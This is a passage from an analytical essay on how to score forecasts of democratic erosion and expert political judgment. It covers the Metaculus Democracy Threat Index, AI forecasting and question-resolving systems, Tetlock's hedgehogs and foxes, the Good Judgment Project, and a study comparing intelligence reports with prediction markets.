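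Finally, someone has to decide disputed cases, and the site must be able to annul a question so that nobody is scored on it. Metaculus mistakenly resolved the deployment question as yes for 2025–2026, then annulled it and relaunched it in July 2026, according to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). Annulment is fairer than a wrong answer, but it isn't neutral, because claims with hard-to-define concepts are the most likely to drop out of a track record, and structural analysis has many of these.

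### An admiral runs for Congress

The Metaculus index question *Will an active duty U.S. senior military leader join an election campaign* also covers leaders who accept a civilian executive position. On January 20, 2026, Nancy Lacore, a retired vice admiral and former chief of the Navy Reserve, entered a race for the US House of Representatives. Despite the words "active duty" in the title, the criteria included officers who had left active service less than six months earlier, as Lacore had, so the question resolved as yes. Bright Line Watch reports that Metaculus forecasters still put the chance at 7% when the question resolved, months after her announcement.

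Ashford (2026) reported in *Former Navy Reserve chief announces bid for SC's 1st District* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had removed Lacore from her post the previous August without giving her a reason. The Associated Press described the firing as one of several aimed at perceived critics of President Trump. Lacore retired on December 1, decided the same day to run, and entered the race as a Democrat. She told the newspaper, "I think our military is being politicized."

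Someone who believes the military is losing its neutrality would probably point to her dismissal, which the question did not cover. Her candidacy did count, but so would the candidacy of an officer with no grievance who had retired on schedule and run as a Republican. The yes resolution is therefore weak evidence for the thesis, though the thesis may well be right.

A question can also be too narrow to capture a correct prediction. Another index question was whether the Justice Department would announce an investigation or prosecution of a high-profile member of the opposing party. Only current or former presidents and vice presidents, top congressional leaders and managers of a past impeachment of the sitting president qualify. The Trump administration had prosecuted former FBI Director James Comey and New York Attorney General Letitia James, but neither had held any of those positions,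 and in August 2026 the question was still open at 45%. An analyst who had predicted prosecutions of the president's opponents would have been right but received no credit on this question.

### Thirty-nine questions instead of one

Accidents like these matter less in a cluster of questions. When Lacore's candidacy raised one question's probability from 7% to 100%, the average of 39 questions rose by only 0.93/39, or 2.4 percentage points. A cluster can also cover several meanings of a thesis, so analysts who expected politicization through dismissals and analysts who expected it through campaigning would both find a question that fits.

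Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence. Suppose an event is 1.5 times as likely if democracy is eroding as if it isn't. Someone who starts with a 50% probability of erosion should move to 60% after seeing the event, because the odds rise from 1 to 1.5. Five such events multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which raises the probability from 50% to 88%. When such events fail to happen, the odds go back down.

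The multiplication is valid only if the events have no common cause apart from erosion itself. Several index questions depend on the leaders of the Justice Department, including whether they override normal procedures to protect the president's allies, whether they do so to pursue opponents, and whether they decline to act on a contempt referral. One determined attorney general could produce all of these, so together they are weaker evidence than independent events would be. Bosse and colleagues want tournament questions to be as independent as possible, so that forecasters can't win through one lucky guess. Questions about a single thesis can't be fully independent, because their answers are supposed to move together if the thesis is true.

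After two questions were annulled, 37 remained for 2025–2026, and by August 2026 the events in 11 of them had occurred. The president had pardoned or commuted the sentences of at least ten affiliated people, the government had opened investigations of at least five top universities, a federal court had held part of the executive branch in contempt, and Congress had passed new limits on voting or registration. Four of the eleven events had happened before the launch, so they did not test anyone's foresight. Five of the other seven were the questions to which forecasters had given the highest probabilities. The remaining two were Lacore's candidacy and a government contract.

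The count of eleven is hard to interpret alone, because a running count of yes answers can't fall, whatever happens to democracy. The political scientists whom Bright Line Watch surveys rated US democracy at 57 out of 100 in February and March 2026 and at 60 in July, their highest rating of Trump's second term. Metaculus forecasters had earlier expected a rating of 50 for the end of 2025, but Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) reports that the experts surveyed just before the US raid on Venezuela gave 60. The rating reflects experts' overall judgment, while the index gives equal weight to every event, so a suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, would raise the average no more than a retired admiral's campaign did. Many of the questions also concern attempts, which count even if the courts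 stop them.

Metaculus checked how the same questions would have turned out in 2021–2022 and 2023–2024. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a mostly favorable blog post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, explains why those results are an unreliable base rate. Bright Line Watch wrote the questions in 2025, when new threats were on people's minds and events that had already happened would have made dull questions. Alexander's example is the bribery question, which covers purchases of a cryptocurrency linked to the president. Only Republicans have used that channel so far. Leaving it out would have biased the question toward finding corruption among Democrats, but nobody can show that Bright Line Watch searched equally hard for Democratic forms of corruption.

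A commenter on the Metaculus announcement went further, calling Bright Line Watch a group of left-wing academics who had listed things the current administration might do and left out anything embarrassing to Democrats. Metaculus replied that it would reconsider the label "nonpartisan" but that the group had also harshly criticized the Biden administration. The historical answers aren't entirely one-sided. For 2023–2024, when Joe Biden was president, Metaculus recorded that a high-profile opponent of the president was indicted and that the Justice Department failed to act on a contempt referral.

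Even accurate forecasters can't correct a biased selection of questions. The best protection is probably to have supporters and skeptics of the thesis write the questions together and agree beforehand which answers would count against it. A fixed list of questions also becomes more useful with age, Alexander points out, because the biases of 2025 will fit the politics of 2035 less closely.

### Forecasting the world and forecasting the wording

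Bright Line Watch compared the Metaculus crowd with three AI forecasting systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, which have all ranked in the top ten in Metaculus tournaments. Preseen and FutureSearch gave Lacore's question a probability near 100% because they had found her candidacy and concluded that it already met the criteria. FutureSearch also found that the Department of Homeland Security had awarded GEO Group a contract worth over $100 million without competition, after the company gave $1 million to a political committee linked to Trump. Metaculus then resolved both questions as yes. The table shows these and four other questions to which at least one AI system gave a high probability because of something that had already happened.

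| Event in 2025–2026 | Metaculus | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior military leader joins a campaign or takes a civilian post | 7% | 24% | 100% | 99% | Yes |
| Large agency benefit after a $1 million expenditure | 13% | 31% | 97% | 92% | Yes |
| A state loses its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% | Open |
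| Investigation or prosecution of a high-profile opponent | 45% | 41% | 84% | 89% | Open |
| Administration alters or delays a major economic indicator | 25% | 14% | 38% | 85% | Open |
| Executive official orders police not to enforce a court order | 19% | 8% | 67% | 14% | Open |

In the four open cases, Bright Line Watch did not think the evidence was strong enough to recommend a yes. The AI systems were therefore useful for finding candidate events but unreliable for judging whether those events qualified. They also helped expose a faulty question, on whether the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission would approve a $5 billion merger after a related $1 million expenditure. Preseen and FutureSearch cited past deals such as Capital One's purchase of Discover. After looking into them, Metaculus concluded that the criteria misstated the two agencies' roles in mergers and required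 nonpublic information about when the agencies had become involved, so it annulled the question.

A forecast on such a question combines a prediction about the world with a prediction about how someone will read the criteria. Suppose a borderline event has already happened. A forecaster who knows about it sees a 60% chance that Metaculus will count it and, if not, a 10% chance of a new, clear-cut event before the deadline. That forecaster should answer 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 64%. Another forecaster, who hasn't heard of the borderline event, sees the same 10% chance of a new one and answers 10%. Their forecasts differ by 54 points even though they agree about what is likely to happen in the country.

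The index data fit this explanation. The correlation between the Metaculus forecasts and the median AI forecasts was 0.30 across the 2025–2026 questions and 0.88 for 2027–2028, when no past event can qualify. Part of that increase comes from events that had already occurred once, which both sets of forecasts rated as likely to happen again. The fairer comparison uses only the questions that had not yet resolved as yes. Their correlation for 2027–2028 was 0.65, still more than twice the 2025–2026 figure. Timing may also explain some of the disagreement. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) dates the AI forecasts to between June 16 and July 27, and the Metaculus forecasts to August 11.

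The wording of questions can noticeably distort a track record. If one scored only the last forecasts before resolution, the crowd's 7% and 13% would have Brier scores of 0.86 and 0.76. Over 37 questions, these two would add 0.04 to the average, enough to change the order of two good forecasters. People who bet on such questions need to be good at checking the fine print against the news, but that is a different skill from understanding American politics. A political scientist can lose to a more careful reader of the criteria without being wrong about political science. The remaining 2025–2026 questions stay open until December 31, 2026, so the crowd's final record could still look better or worse than it did in August.

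### Questions written and settled by language models

Writing and settling questions by hand is slow. An expert forecaster who checked answers for Bosse and colleagues needed 13 minutes per question on average, even with AI assistance. Their company, FutureSearch, therefore built a system that uses language models to write and settle the questions.

The system starts from a text, usually a news article. A model with web access reads it and drafts up to seven rough questions, and another model adds definitions, a deadline and a source. Other models then rate each question on its quality, its clarity and whether a model will be able to settle it, and the system keeps only questions with the top rating on all three. In the autumn of 2025, 2,500 texts produced 14,073 drafts, of which 1,499 remained after filtering and removing duplicates. In January 2026, three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro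 looked up each answer, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 settled any disagreements.

Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous and that the system settled about 95% correctly. Both estimates come from a random sample of 100 questions that the expert settled by hand. The expert would have annulled three, and the system made four errors. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a common correction for small samples, raises the annulment rate to 3.9% and the error rate to 4.9%. The annulment rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 8.4%. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, so the sample is too small to establish that the automated questions are better. Outside forecasters who read a different set of 149 questions rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and another 17% as trivial or uninteresting.

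Two of the resolver's four mistakes were wrong answers, and the other two were questions it should have annulled. It annulled only one of the three questions that the expert annulled, and the Gemini models on their own would have annulled none of the 1,499. They tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. Bright Line Watch's trouble with mergers and troop deployments was similar, in that the right response was to doubt the question. Newer models are probably better at recognizing such questions, but they would have to be tested on disputed ones, and most news-based questions are not disputed.

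Neither percentage measures whether a question is faithful to the text it came from. Bosse and colleagues used the articles only as inspiration, and the 96% covers only the one in nine drafts that passed the filters. Applied to a long political essay, the same process might produce only clear questions but discard the essay's main thesis.

Extracting an author's own predictions is a different task, and there is less evidence on how well models do it. A prompt that GitHub user jonnyspicer published for this task shows how the author's uncertainty can be lost. It instructs a language model to find predictions about AI in a text and rewrite each as a clear statement that people can check later. If the author gave no date, the model picks a reasonable year. The output may contain only the statement and the year, so there is no separate field for a probability. The prompt's sample passage mentions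 a research project that "seems maybe doable", and a model that rewrites this as a clear declarative sentence is likely to drop the "maybe".

Lehner and colleagues avoided this loss by keeping the author's wording and having readers infer a probability from it. An automated version could do the same by storing the original sentence beside each extracted question. Readers could then judge how confident the author sounded, and the author could object to an invented deadline before the outcome was known.

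## How accurate political experts and pundits have been

Anyone who turns an essay into forecasting questions has to guess its deadlines and its author's confidence. In the best-known study of expert accuracy, Tetlock avoided this guesswork by asking experts for probabilities directly. He began in the 1980s, when American liberals and conservatives were making opposite predictions about how the Soviet Union would respond to US policy. In *How to Win at Forecasting* (2012), he recalled that nobody foresaw the course Mikhail Gorbachev took, yet afterwards nearly everybody had a compelling explanation for it. He published the study's results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

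### Twenty years of questions for 284 experts

Tetlock studied 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living, including journalists, economists, foreign policy specialists and intelligence analysts. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, Collins reports that they typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years of experience. They took part anonymously, and over nearly two decades Tetlock asked them whether apartheid would end peacefully, whether Quebec would secede from Canada, and how fast economies would grow.

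A question usually had three possible outcomes: something would stay about the same, increase or decrease. For economic growth, the options might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%. Each expert divided ten points among the three, so six points meant a probability of 60%.

Accounts of the study differ on its size. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) gives some 28,000 predictions, while a press article quoted in *the dismal performance* (ayjay, 2010) gives 82,361. These are probably counts of different things, perhaps questions answered and probabilities stated. An expert who rated three outcomes answered one question but stated three probabilities, and 82,361 divided by three is about 27,450. A modest share of questions with only two options would raise that to 28,000. On this reading, each expert answered roughly a hundred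 questions.

### Better than chance, worse than a simple rule

The popular summary of the book is that experts forecast no better than a dart-throwing chimpanzee, meaning a forecaster who gives each of the three outcomes a probability of 33%. In their own summary, Gardner and Tetlock write that the average expert was a little more accurate than random guessing. *Chimps (with training) Better at Forecasting* (Swanson, 2005) reproduces one of the harsher accounts, which ranks the experts below the chimpanzee based on their calibration alone.

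A chimpanzee is very hard to beat on calibration. If the three outcomes happen equally often, someone who always gives each one 33% is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about politics. Suppose an expert gives one favored outcome 60% and the other two 20% each, and the favorite happens half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. This expert is overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.005 against the chimpanzee's zero. But the forecasts are informative, because the favorites happen twice as often as each alternative. The expert is therefore more accurate overall, with an average Brier score over the three outcomes of 0.213 against the chimpanzee's 0.222.

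Popular accounts also tend to leave out how badly non-specialists did. Tetlock's unsophisticated forecasters were Berkeley undergraduates, and Collins calls their performance "truly woeful", well below that of the experts. So basic knowledge of world affairs helped a lot, but additional expertise did not seem to help much. Accuracy did not depend on years of experience, and experts did no better in their own fields than outside them. Gardner and Tetlock put the point of diminishing returns near the knowledge level of "attentive readers of high-quality news outlets".

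Experts lost more clearly to statistics. A simple rule that predicted more of the same was slightly more accurate than the average expert, and formal statistical models beat every group of people in the study. The simple rule is the relevant benchmark for someone deciding whether to pay for an expert's forecast, because it is free. Its success does not necessarily count against structural theories, since an analyst who believes that lasting forces govern politics has good reason to expect more of the same. Tetlock's experts tended to overrate the chance of change.

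The experts were also too sure of themselves. Tetlock found that when they said they were 80 or 90% confident, they were often right only 60 or 70% of the time. He also found that it was very hard for them to do appreciably better than chance when predicting events more than about a year away.

### Hedgehogs, foxes and famous pundits

Some experts did much better than others, and the difference was in how they thought. Tetlock divided them into foxes and hedgehogs, labels he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had contrasted the fox, which knows many things, with the hedgehog, which knows one big thing. Hedgehogs applied a single analytical tool to many subjects, accumulated arguments for one side and often called events certain or impossible. Foxes drew on several tools and sources, frequently used words like "however" and "although" in their explanations, and changed their minds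 more readily after a surprise. According to Gardner and Tetlock, hedgehogs did much worse than random guessing, while foxes did slightly better than random guessing and sometimes slightly better than the extrapolation rule. Ideology, qualifications and access to classified information did not distinguish the two groups.

An analyst who explains many outcomes by a few lasting forces is close to Tetlock's description of a hedgehog, so the result is relevant to structural analysis, but it applies to individual hedgehogs. Much of their error came from extreme forecasts in opposite directions, which cancel out when averaged. Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat only about 70% of individual foxes. Someone who reads several hedgehogs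 with opposing theories and takes a middle estimate may therefore lose little accuracy by ignoring the foxes.

Considering many detailed scenarios made foxes less accurate. In one exercise, Tetlock had experts split a question, such as whether Canada would break up, into many detailed sub-scenarios and estimate the probability of each. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but their total averaged 1.58 across all experts and 2.09 among foxes. Even after the foxes rescaled their probabilities to total 1, they were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

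Tetlock's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, describes "a perversely inverse relationship" between his indicators of good judgment and the qualities that the media prize in pundits. The media want people who can win ideological fights, which hedgehogs are good at. In a reply to Gardner and Tetlock, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that audiences value commentators who are impressive and easy to classify, and care less about accuracy than they claim. If so, editors who give audiences what they want will pick hedgehogs, who were already worse forecasters, so the link between fame and error does not mean that fame makes anyone less accurate.

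### Objections to the questions

Several experts thought that Tetlock had asked the wrong questions. The economist Bryan Caplan, who otherwise admired the book, complained on Econlib (2007) that the questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". Tetlock deliberately avoided what he called dumb questions, which any informed person could answer. He also offered fixed options, so the chimp's random guesses could never include absurd answers such as economic growth of a million percent.

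The headline result depends heavily on the choice of questions. Suppose half of them had been so easy that the expert in the example above could assign the right answer a probability of 98% and still be well calibrated. That expert's average score would fall from 0.213 to about 0.11, half the chimpanzee's 0.222, without any gain in knowledge. Caplan's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the chimpanzee as a measure of what experts know. It is a weaker defense of experts when they are compared with the extrapolation rule, which would also do well on most easy questions and which Collins considers the proper baseline.

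Collins adds that the experts were filling in a survey with nothing at stake, and probably answered many questions off the top of their heads. An expert writing a long report might do better. But the experts did no better inside their own fields than outside them, and one would expect expertise to improve even quick answers.

Bueno de Mesquita (2010), a political scientist who forecasts with game theory, accepted Tetlock's results but argued that they were unsurprising. In his view, expertise is an unusual accumulation of facts, and predicting from facts requires a reliable method. John Cochrane, an economist, replied to Gardner and Tetlock that economists' real skill is saying what effects a policy would have, which Tetlock's questions mostly did not cover and which requires a different kind of test.

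The participants themselves offered weaker defenses once the results were in. Many said that a failed forecast had nearly come true and should not count against them. Collins notes that almost none of them excused their rivals' near misses in the same way. Some hedgehogs said that their predictions would come true over a longer period. A few may have been right, but most could not be, because the hedgehogs held incompatible theories about where history was heading.

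### What the Good Judgment Project added

*Expert Political Judgment* helped persuade the US intelligence community to pay for a larger test, the IARPA tournament that Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams and a control group competed between 2011 and 2015. Most questions concerned events between a month and a year away. The organizers picked questions for which a reasonable forecast would be between 10% and 90%, so few questions had obvious answers or concerned very unlikely catastrophes.

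The participants were mostly volunteers with an interest in politics, so the tournament is weak evidence of how accurate professional pundits are. It did establish that accuracy on such questions is partly a lasting skill. The project named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters, and about 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next. If accuracy had been pure luck, only about 2% would have kept it. Some of that persistence may have come from working in teams with other superforecasters, since teamwork improved accuracy.

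According to Tetlock, the other gains began with short training modules that warned forecasters about common biases and taught them to start from comparable past cases. An algorithm then combined the forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to people with good records. Finally, it pushed the combined probability further from 50%, by an amount the researchers had estimated from earlier data. This helps because an average is often too cautious. If five people each hold a different piece of evidence for an event and each says 70%, someone with all five pieces would say more than 70%.

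These results do not contradict the discouraging ones from 2005. The new questions had shorter deadlines, forecasters could look things up and revise their answers, and the most accurate forecasts came from groups. Before the tournament's results were in, Gardner and Tetlock had expected forecasters to reach the limit of what is predictable fairly quickly. Tetlock later wrote that some participants were far more accurate than he would have thought possible.

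The famous 30% advantage in accuracy over intelligence analysts with access to classified information came from comparing the analysts with the project's best-performing method of combining forecasts. Researchers singled out that method after seeing the results, which makes the margin look larger than it would have been if they had named one method in advance. In an article for the political science site Good Authority, Sam Winter-Levy and Jacob Trefethen incorrectly credited the advantage to superforecasters. The review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* at first did the same, then changed its description.

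### Cautious analysts and overconfident officials

The written forecasts of professional intelligence analysts look better than Tetlock's surveys would suggest. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by the Middle East division of Canada's intelligence secretariat and found good calibration. Where the analysts erred, they were underconfident, as events they considered likely happened more often than they had said. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgments on nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates and found early overconfidence that declined over time. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports both results, but its own data point to the opposite conclusion.

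Friedman surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who were attending four military colleges and training programs. Between 2015 and 2023, they made 63,130 judgments about statements such as "NATO's members spend more money on defense than the rest of the world combined." Most statements concerned current facts, and only 2,546 judgments were forecasts. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

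The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by answering 50% to everything. The statements they thought more probable were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled the benefit of this knowledge. If statements are true 57% of the time, answering 90% gives an expected Brier score of 0.354, while answering 60% gives 0.246. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

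Friedman compares the officials with two other groups. The table shows how often statements were true or events happened at two levels of stated probability.

| Group | Stated 80% | Stated 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project forecasters | 75% | 85% |
| National security officials | 55% | 62% |
| Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task platform | 55% | 55% |

The gap between the officials and the Good Judgment Project's forecasters is hard to interpret because the forecasters answered different questions and had time for research. The comparison with the online workers is sounder because they took the same survey as one group of officials. On this evidence, a career in national security does little to reduce overconfidence in quick judgments.

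The officials also leaned toward believing whatever statement they read. Friedman randomly gave some of them a statement and others its opposite. For example, half might judge whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half whether ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two groups' average probabilities should add up to about 100%. Across 280 questions, the total averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% on 244 of them. A biased choice of topics can't explain this, because every claim was paired with its reverse. Experts asked about a list of alarming events will therefore probably give slightly inflated probabilities.

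A random group of officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had not read the warning. Nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. The effect is impressive for so little effort, but 0.274 is still worse than the score from answering 50% every time. Friedman measured the effect only within the same short survey, so it is unknown from these data whether it lasts.

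The officials were giving first impressions, while the Canadian analysts had produced forecasts as part of their regular work. Friedman suggests that an organization may correct, or even overcorrect, its members' natural overconfidence. If so, the same advice can't suit both groups. Friedman tells officials to treat a feeling of 90% certainty as closer to 60%. An analyst whose 80% forecasts come true 90% of the time would make their forecasts worse by following that advice, since moving from 80% to 60% would raise the expected penalty for miscalibration from 0.01 to 0.09.

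### Political scientists on threats to democracy

Bright Line Watch, which later helped create the Democracy Threat Index, had for years asked political scientists for probabilities in its surveys. *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, a report Little wrote with the group, checked forecasts of 69 events that would have been clearly bad for US democracy and whose outcomes were known. An average of 254 experts forecast each event. Their average probability was about 45%, but 22% of the events occurred. In the October 2024 survey, the average probability was 44%, and 11% of the events occurred.

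The errors below are Brier scores. The score for a constant 22% forecast is calculated from the share of events that occurred (0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 0.17) and does not appear in Little's report.

| Forecast of the 69 events | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% for every event | 0.25 |
| Individual experts | 0.20 |
| Median of the experts | 0.17 |
| 22% for every event | 0.17 |
| Individual experts, adjusted for pessimism | 0.14 |
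| Median of the experts, adjusted for pessimism | 0.10 |

The median expert did no better than someone who gave every event a 22% chance, but nobody could have known in advance that 22% was the right constant. Someone who shared the experts' general pessimism and always said 45% would have scored 0.22, worse than even the individual experts. The experts could evidently tell likely events from unlikely ones, but lost much of the benefit by setting nearly all their probabilities too high. Little puts the individual experts' improvement over random chance at 13%, which doesn't fit the table. Their error of 0.20 is 20% below the 0.25 for random chance, and a 13% improvement would require an error of about 0.22.

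The medians were very informative at both ends of the scale. Of the 40 events with a median below 50%, only the indictment of Hunter Biden occurred. Of the 16 with a median above 75%, 13 occurred. Lowering the middle probabilities while barely changing the highest ones therefore improves the score a great deal.

The adjusted figure of 0.10 probably overstates the accuracy of the adjusted forecasts. Little used a flexible curve to estimate how often events occurred at each probability the experts gave, then scored the adjusted forecasts on the same 69 events. He describes no test on other events. With so few events, a flexible curve will fit some chance patterns in the sample as well as the experts' real bias. The Good Judgment Project avoided this problem by estimating its adjustments from earlier data.

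Forecasts from November 2024 about Donald Trump's second term offer a fairer test, because Little published the adjusted numbers before the outcomes were known. The adjustment lowered the probability that Trump would create a board to review generals from 70% to 41%, and that the Senate parliamentarian would be removed by June 2025 from 50% to 14%. The adjustment assumes that political scientists exaggerate threats from this administration as much as they exaggerated earlier ones. If they have become more realistic, or the threats have grown, the adjusted numbers will be too low.

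The experts' error may not be pessimism, because Bright Line Watch asked about only nine events that were not clearly negative, too few for a comparison. Some of the excess could come from the tendency Friedman found to believe any statement on a questionnaire. That tendency probably explains only a minor part, since it added about five points to the average statement in his data and the political scientists were 23 points too high. The 69 outcomes also amount to fewer than 69 independent tests, because one disputed election can make a dozen bad events happen together.

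Expertise helped here, unlike in Tetlock's study. Specialists in American politics were the most accurate, with an error below 0.20, though they too overstated the risk by almost 20 points. Respondents from outside political science had errors only slightly below 0.25. The experts who gave US democracy the lowest ratings were the most pessimistic and among the least accurate. Respondents who had answered ten or more surveys were more accurate than those who had answered one or two.

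The experts choose whether to respond. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 5 to 10% of the discipline responds to any one survey. It also reports that experts rate US democracy about ten points higher than the general public does. The public might therefore have been even more pessimistic about the 69 events, but nobody in these studies scored the public's forecasts.

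### The right mistake

Tetlock often heard experts who gave too many warnings defend themselves with an argument he named "the right mistake". They argue that a forecaster should prefer to overestimate the danger of a coup, because a false alarm causes some embarrassment, while a missed coup can end a country's democracy. Intelligence agencies face the same choice under political pressure. Tetlock describes them as more willing to sound alarms after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and less willing after the false alarm over weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

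The Brier score ignores whether a false alarm or a missed event does more harm. It penalizes a 40% forecast for an event that doesn't happen exactly as much as a 60% forecast for an event that does. Officials can weigh those harms later, when they decide what to do. If an unprepared disaster would be ten times as bad as taking a precaution, the precaution is worth taking whenever the probability is above 10%. An official who hears an honest 12% will take it. An expert who believes the probability is 5% but says 20% to get the precaution taken has made the official's decision without saying so, and officials who notice will start to discount the next warning.

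Collins reports that Tetlock tried several ways of adjusting the scores to give hedgehogs credit for such mistakes, but none closed the gap with the foxes. Gardner and Tetlock still concede that when something truly surprising happens, some hedgehogs have usually predicted it, though hedgehogs also raise many false alarms. They consider it a value judgment whether the few successes justify the false alarms. A government that can cheaply investigate each alarm may want some hedgehogs on its staff, even though their average scores are poor.

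### Records on different questions

*Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* (2011), a study by students at Hamilton College, scored 472 predictions that 26 American columnists and television commentators made around the time of the 2008 election. Nine of the 26 did better than a coin flip. The study is useful as a rough picture of the group, and it covers what pundits published, which Tetlock's anonymous surveys did not. It is much weaker as a ranking of the 26, because each chose what to predict instead of answering a shared list of questions.

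Suppose one columnist predicts that each of twenty bills will fail in Congress and is right about nineteen (95%), while another calls twenty close elections and gets fourteen right (70%). A reader who knew only that most bills fail could have matched the first columnist. Brier scores, where lower is better, also favor the columnist with the easier questions. Giving each bill a 5% chance of passing yields 0.0475, while giving each chosen election winner a 70% chance yields 0.21, even though the second columnist supplied information that readers lacked.

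The same difficulty affects Bueno de Mesquita's claim, in the exchange with Gardner and Tetlock, that game-theory methods like his were accurate about 90% of the time. That figure could be excellent or ordinary, depending on how hard the questions were. Bueno de Mesquita publishes predictions before the outcomes are known, which few of his rivals do, and in May 2010 he told an investment group that the Egyptian president Hosni Mubarak would probably fall within a year. His model takes its inputs from experts on each country, so Gardner and Tetlock asked whether it could beat the average forecast of those same experts on questions that a neutral party had chosen.

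Dividing each person's record by a measure of difficulty helps only if someone can judge beforehand how hard each question is, and for a unique political event that judgment is itself a forecast. It is safer to have both people answer the same questions and compare their scores on each one. A hard question then worsens both scores, and only the difference between them counts.

### How many questions a comparison needs

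Even when commentators are scored on the same questions, it takes many predictions to distinguish skill from luck. The Hamilton students had about 18 predictions per commentator. Someone who flipped a coin for 18 yes-or-no predictions would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time, so at least one of 26 coin-flippers would probably score high enough to seem skilled.

Winter-Levy and Trefethen proposed that opinion writers make one testable prediction a week, so that readers could grade each writer on about 50 results a year. To see how well 50 results can distinguish two columnists, suppose that one's true Brier score is better than the other's by 0.05. This is a substantial gap, about as large as the one between the individual forecasts and a constant 50% in Little's data. But the difference in scores on a single question varies much more than that. If two columnists' forecasts are 25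 points apart on events that are really even chances, the difference in their scores has a standard deviation of 0.25.

A standard formula gives the number of shared questions needed. It uses 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.25 / 0.05)² = 14² = 196

At 50 predictions a year, detecting the gap with 80% reliability takes almost four years. After one year, the test would detect it only about 29% of the time, and the smallest difference it could find with 80% reliability would be about 0.10. A ranking of two columnists after one year would therefore mostly reflect luck.

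The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, which political questions rarely are. If they come in groups of four, each about a single crisis, and the score differences within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3, or 1.9, to about 372 questions, which would take more than seven years to collect. Few columnists hold the same beliefs and cover the same subjects for that long. An editor could assess columnists as a group more quickly. Ten writers covering unrelated subjects would produce 500 forecasts a year, enough to tell whether such writers beat a simple benchmark on average, but too few to identify the best of them.

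## Written analysis compared with prediction markets

Columnists pick their own subjects, so two of them seldom forecast the same events. A scorer can instead compare a piece of writing directly with a prediction market by posting its claims as questions for traders to price. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, did this with classified US intelligence reports.

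### Ninety-nine questions from classified reports

The 41 reports appeared between October 2012 and May 2014 and covered more than 30 regions. Each gave the consensus of analysts from several agencies who were among the leading experts on its subject. The agencies also ran their own prediction market on a classified network, where traders bet points instead of money. Thousands of people had joined it, and several hundred traded regularly.

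Stastny and Lehner drew 99 usable questions from the reports and worded 71 of them precisely. They illustrate the method with an invented passage in which analysts "cannot rule out" that one armed group will confront another's militia and set off widespread fighting. The precise question is whether the two sides will clash before January 1, 2014, with at least 100 deaths in a week and at least ten on each side. The other 28 questions kept the reports' vaguer wording, such as whether elements of the first group would "seek to confront" the militia.

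Five experienced analysts who did not trade in the market then read the reports. For each question, a reader gave four probabilities in a fixed order:

1. the reader's own forecast before opening the report
2. the probability that the report implied
3. the probability that the report implied in light of news since its publication
4. the reader's own forecast after reading

The second of these is the imputed probability, as in Lehner's earlier study of unclassified documents. The readers had demanding jobs and could not cover everything, so most questions had two or three readers and 16 had only one. Readers often disagreed, and on 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, their imputed probabilities were at least 50 percentage points apart.

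The researchers compared each imputed probability with the market price on the day the reader submitted it. The average gap between probability and outcome was 0.416 for the reports and 0.302 for the market, and the market was closer on 69 of the 99 questions. The market's advantage was just as large on the 28 questions that kept the vague wording (0.127) as on the precise ones (0.107), so thresholds such as 100 deaths can't explain it, even if they changed what the report meant.

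### The market's newer information

Unlike a market price, a published report does not change with the news. The questions from a report went up on the market 13 to 237 days after it was published, so traders knew things that its authors could not have known. Stastny and Lehner checked in two ways whether this explained the result.

The market's advantage in absolute error was 0.170 for questions with delays of up to 35 days, 0.117 for delays of 36 to 50 days, and 0.017 for longer delays. If traders had won because they had newer information, their advantage should have grown with the delay. But the delays weren't random, and the 24 questions with the longest delays may have differed from the others in ways that hid the benefit of newer information.

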